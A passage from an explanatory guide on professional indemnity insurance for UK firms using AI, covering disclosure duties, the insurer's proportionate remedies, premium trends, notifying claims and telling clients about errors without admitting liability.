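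The duty applies when a firm buys, renews or varies a policy, so the Act doesn't oblige the firm to report every new tool in between, though the policy may. Solicitors Journal's *Generative AI and solicitors professional indemnity risks* recommends keeping the insurer informed during the policy period, which is sensible before a big change such as launching a client chatbot.

### What a careless answer can cost

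An insurer can't refuse a claim just because the firm left something out. It has to show that, with a fair presentation, it would have refused the business or offered different terms. A schedule to the Act, *Insurers' remedies for qualifying breaches*, sets out what the insurer can then do, depending on what those terms would have been.

If the insurer would have charged more, it can reduce the claim in proportion:

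share of the claim paid = premium actually charged ÷ premium it would have charged

Suppose the accounting firm paid a £20,000 premium, and the insurer would have charged £25,000 if it had known about the unchecked letters. The insurer then has to pay only 80% of a claim. If it would otherwise have paid £500,000, it pays £400,000, so the firm loses £100,000 after saving £5,000 on the premium.

| What the insurer would have done | What it pays on a £500,000 AI claim |
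|---|---|
| Offered the same terms and premium | £500,000 |
| Charged £25,000 | £400,000 |
| Charged £20,000, with a £250,000 sublimit for AI claims | £250,000 |
| Charged £25,000, with the same sublimit | £200,000 |
| Refused to insure the firm | Nothing, but it returns the £20,000 |

The 80% rule also applies to claims that don't involve AI. If the firm made a careless statement about AI and later missed an ordinary filing deadline, the insurer could reduce that claim too. If the insurer would have refused to cover the firm at all, it can cancel the policy from the start.

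These remedies apply to careless and innocent breaches. If the firm knew it was making an unfair presentation, or didn't care, the insurer can refuse every claim and keep the premium. The insurer must prove that the firm knew or didn't care, and must still show that the truth would have changed its decision. Some policies have more generous terms for innocent mistakes, so a firm should ask its broker what its policy provides.

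None of these reductions applies to solicitors' compulsory cover, so the insurer would pay the full £500,000. The SRA lets the insurer recover money afterwards only from people who knowingly or recklessly committed or condoned the breach, and only as far as is just given the harm to the insurer. A partner who made a careless mistake on the form would owe the insurer nothing.

Upper layers don't have this protection. If a firm with £3m of compulsory cover faced a £5m claim, and the upper insurer could make the same reduction to 80%, that insurer would pay £1.6m of the last £2m and the firm would have to pay the other £400,000.

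### Has AI changed premiums?

There is no published sign that using AI has raised the price of solicitors' cover. Lockton's *Portfolio analysis* of renewals between June 2025 and May 2026 shows that premiums fell as a share of fee income for firms of every size, and faster than the year before. For firms with income of £5m to £10m, they fell by more than 15%, compared with the 11% average mentioned earlier, according to Legal Futures' *Law firms saving on PII as “favourable” market continues*.

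Bills fell by less than rates because firms' fees grew by an average of 8.97%. A firm with £2m of fees and a rate of 5% would have paid £100,000. If its fees grew by the average and its rate fell by 11%, it would pay about £97,000 the next year.

Competition explains much of this. Howden counted 52 insurers in the solicitors' market in April 2026, twice as many as in 2019. Almost all offered policies longer than 12 months, typically 18, and 44% of firms took one, up from 9% in 2023. An insurer that expected many AI claims within the next year would have good reason not to fix its price for 18 months.

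Insurers still charge more for work they consider dangerous. In an article for the Law Society before the October 2026 renewals, Piers Winton wrote that conveyancing remained the most closely scrutinised work and had the highest underlying rates. Howden found that only firms doing high-volume consumer claims had few insurers to choose from. Neither reports a surcharge for AI, and Winton lists AI among the things a firm could buy with its savings on premiums. If underwriters agreed with Everywhen's respondents that AI mistakes were the biggest risk, they would probably scrutinise heavy users of AI more closely and charge them more, as they do with conveyancers.

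Prices could still include a small charge for AI. An average fall of 11% would hide that charge if insurers would otherwise have cut rates by 13%. Insurers may also be charging too little. Paul Rogerson wrote that attendees at a 2026 Law Gazette roundtable heard that risks were changing faster than prices reflected. Lockton's figures also end before the SRA's August warning about AI.

There is less detail outside the solicitors' market. Browne Jacobson's *Professional liability* says reports for 2025 showed PI rates generally falling, with further falls expected in 2026. Legal experts quoted in Law360's *Architects Face Liability Risks Over AI Design Reliance* say architects' use of AI is changing how insurers judge risk, which may affect prices later. MinterEllisonRuddWatts expect that firms without clear, documented answers about AI could face higher premiums, sublimits or exclusions. For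 now, good answers are more likely to preserve a firm's choice of insurers than to get it a visible discount for how it handles AI.

### When the firm finds an error

The second time a firm has to talk to its insurer about AI is when it discovers a mistake. It should work through these steps in order, within days if possible:

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Save the prompts, the outputs, the drafts and the record of who checked them, and switch off any automatic deletion. Ask the supplier to keep its logs. Nobody should paste the file into a public chatbot to ask whether the firm is liable. On the Upper Tribunal's reasoning, Solicitors Journal notes, that could destroy legal privilege as well as confidentiality.
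2. **Look for other affected work.** Stop using the template or tool, then search for documents on the same subject from the same period. If the accountant's letter got the tax relief rule wrong, every letter about that relief needs checking.
3. **Notify the insurer before the policy ends.** The firm should not wait for the search to finish. It can report the first letter now, say that others may contain the same error, and send the names as it finds them.
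4. **Tell the client.** Professional rules may require this even if the client hasn't noticed anything.
5. **Admit no liability without the insurer's consent.** This applies from the moment the firm finds the error, including in phone calls and informal emails.

A notification has to identify a specific problem that could lead to a claim, so a letter saying only that the firm uses AI and may have made mistakes would probably achieve nothing. Insurers evidently do reject some notifications, because Pen Underwriting asks firms about past ones that were not accepted as valid. A useful notification states the client, the work, the error, the possible loss and the part AI played. Actuarial Post's *3 common issues with claims notifications in PI insurance* advises keeping organised records so that the insurer can evaluate the notification.

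Timing matters because cover is claims-made. Suppose the accountant discovers the wrong tax letter in August 2026, after the client has sold her shares, and the policy ends on 30 September. The accountant says nothing and hopes HMRC won't notice. When the client claims £63,000 in 2028, that year's insurer may refuse to pay because the firm already knew about the problem when it bought the policy. The 2026 insurer can also refuse because the firm didn't tell it in time. The firm could then have to pay the whole claim itself. An email to the 2026 insurer in August would probably have secured the cover.

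Solicitors are better protected here too. Their compulsory policy can exclude a claim that an earlier policy covers, but not one the firm knew about but failed to report. The insurer may still pursue anyone who knowingly kept quiet.

Some firms hesitate to notify because they fear a higher premium. WTW's *Three common issues with claims notifications in professional indemnity (PI) insurance* (2025) describes one client that reported a claim promptly and kept a favourable claims history, and another that waited four months after a formal letter of claim, by which time its policy had renewed. These are a broker's anecdotes, but Frank Maher of Keystone Law also told Shahid that firms should err on the side of notifying before renewal, because insurers with thinner margins may examine claims more closely.

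### Being open with the client without admitting liability

When things go wrong, solicitors must be honest and open with clients, and explain fully and promptly what happened and its likely impact. This also applies to former clients where the context permits. But the SRA's *Putting matters right when things go wrong, and own interest conflicts* also tells solicitors to consult their insurer as early as possible, and before admitting liability, because they will probably need the insurer's consent. Other professions have their own rules on telling clients, and many PI policies have a similar condition about admitting liability.

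A full explanation of a mistake can look a lot like an admission, so firms usually call the insurer first, agree a letter quickly, and keep to the facts. The accountant could write: "Our letter said the minimum period was one year, but it is two. You may owe about £60,000 more tax than we told you. Please take independent advice, including on whether you have a claim against us." If AI caused the error, a full explanation should probably include that.

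The accountant should not write "we were negligent and will pay the £60,000". That would concede that the client would have waited until December to sell, and disputing this may be the insurer's best defence. An apology is safer because, under the Compensation Act 2006, it is not by itself an admission of negligence, though the insurer should still see the wording.

A solicitor can't advise a client on whether to sue the solicitor's own firm. The SRA suggests that the firm might offer to pay for independent advice, but it has to get the insurer's agreement first if it hopes to recover the cost. Sometimes the firm can still fix the problem itself with the client's informed consent, for example by asking the other side to correct an obvious drafting error. It should record each decision and the reasons for it.

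When the client is about to act on the mistake, warning them quickly matters more than getting the insurer's consent first. If a colleague spots the wrong tax rule two days before the client signs the sale contract, the firm should email the insurer that morning and warn the client the same day. The warning could prevent the whole £60,000 loss, and an insurer would probably not object to that.

If an insurer is slow to reply or wants the firm to keep quiet, a solicitor should still tell the client. Under the compulsory terms, the insurer can't reduce its payment or demand reimbursement because the solicitor breached a policy condition in order to follow SRA rules. Accountants and surveyors may not have the same protection, so they should read the admissions clause before anything goes wrong and ask the insurer to confirm in writing that telling a client the facts won't breach it.
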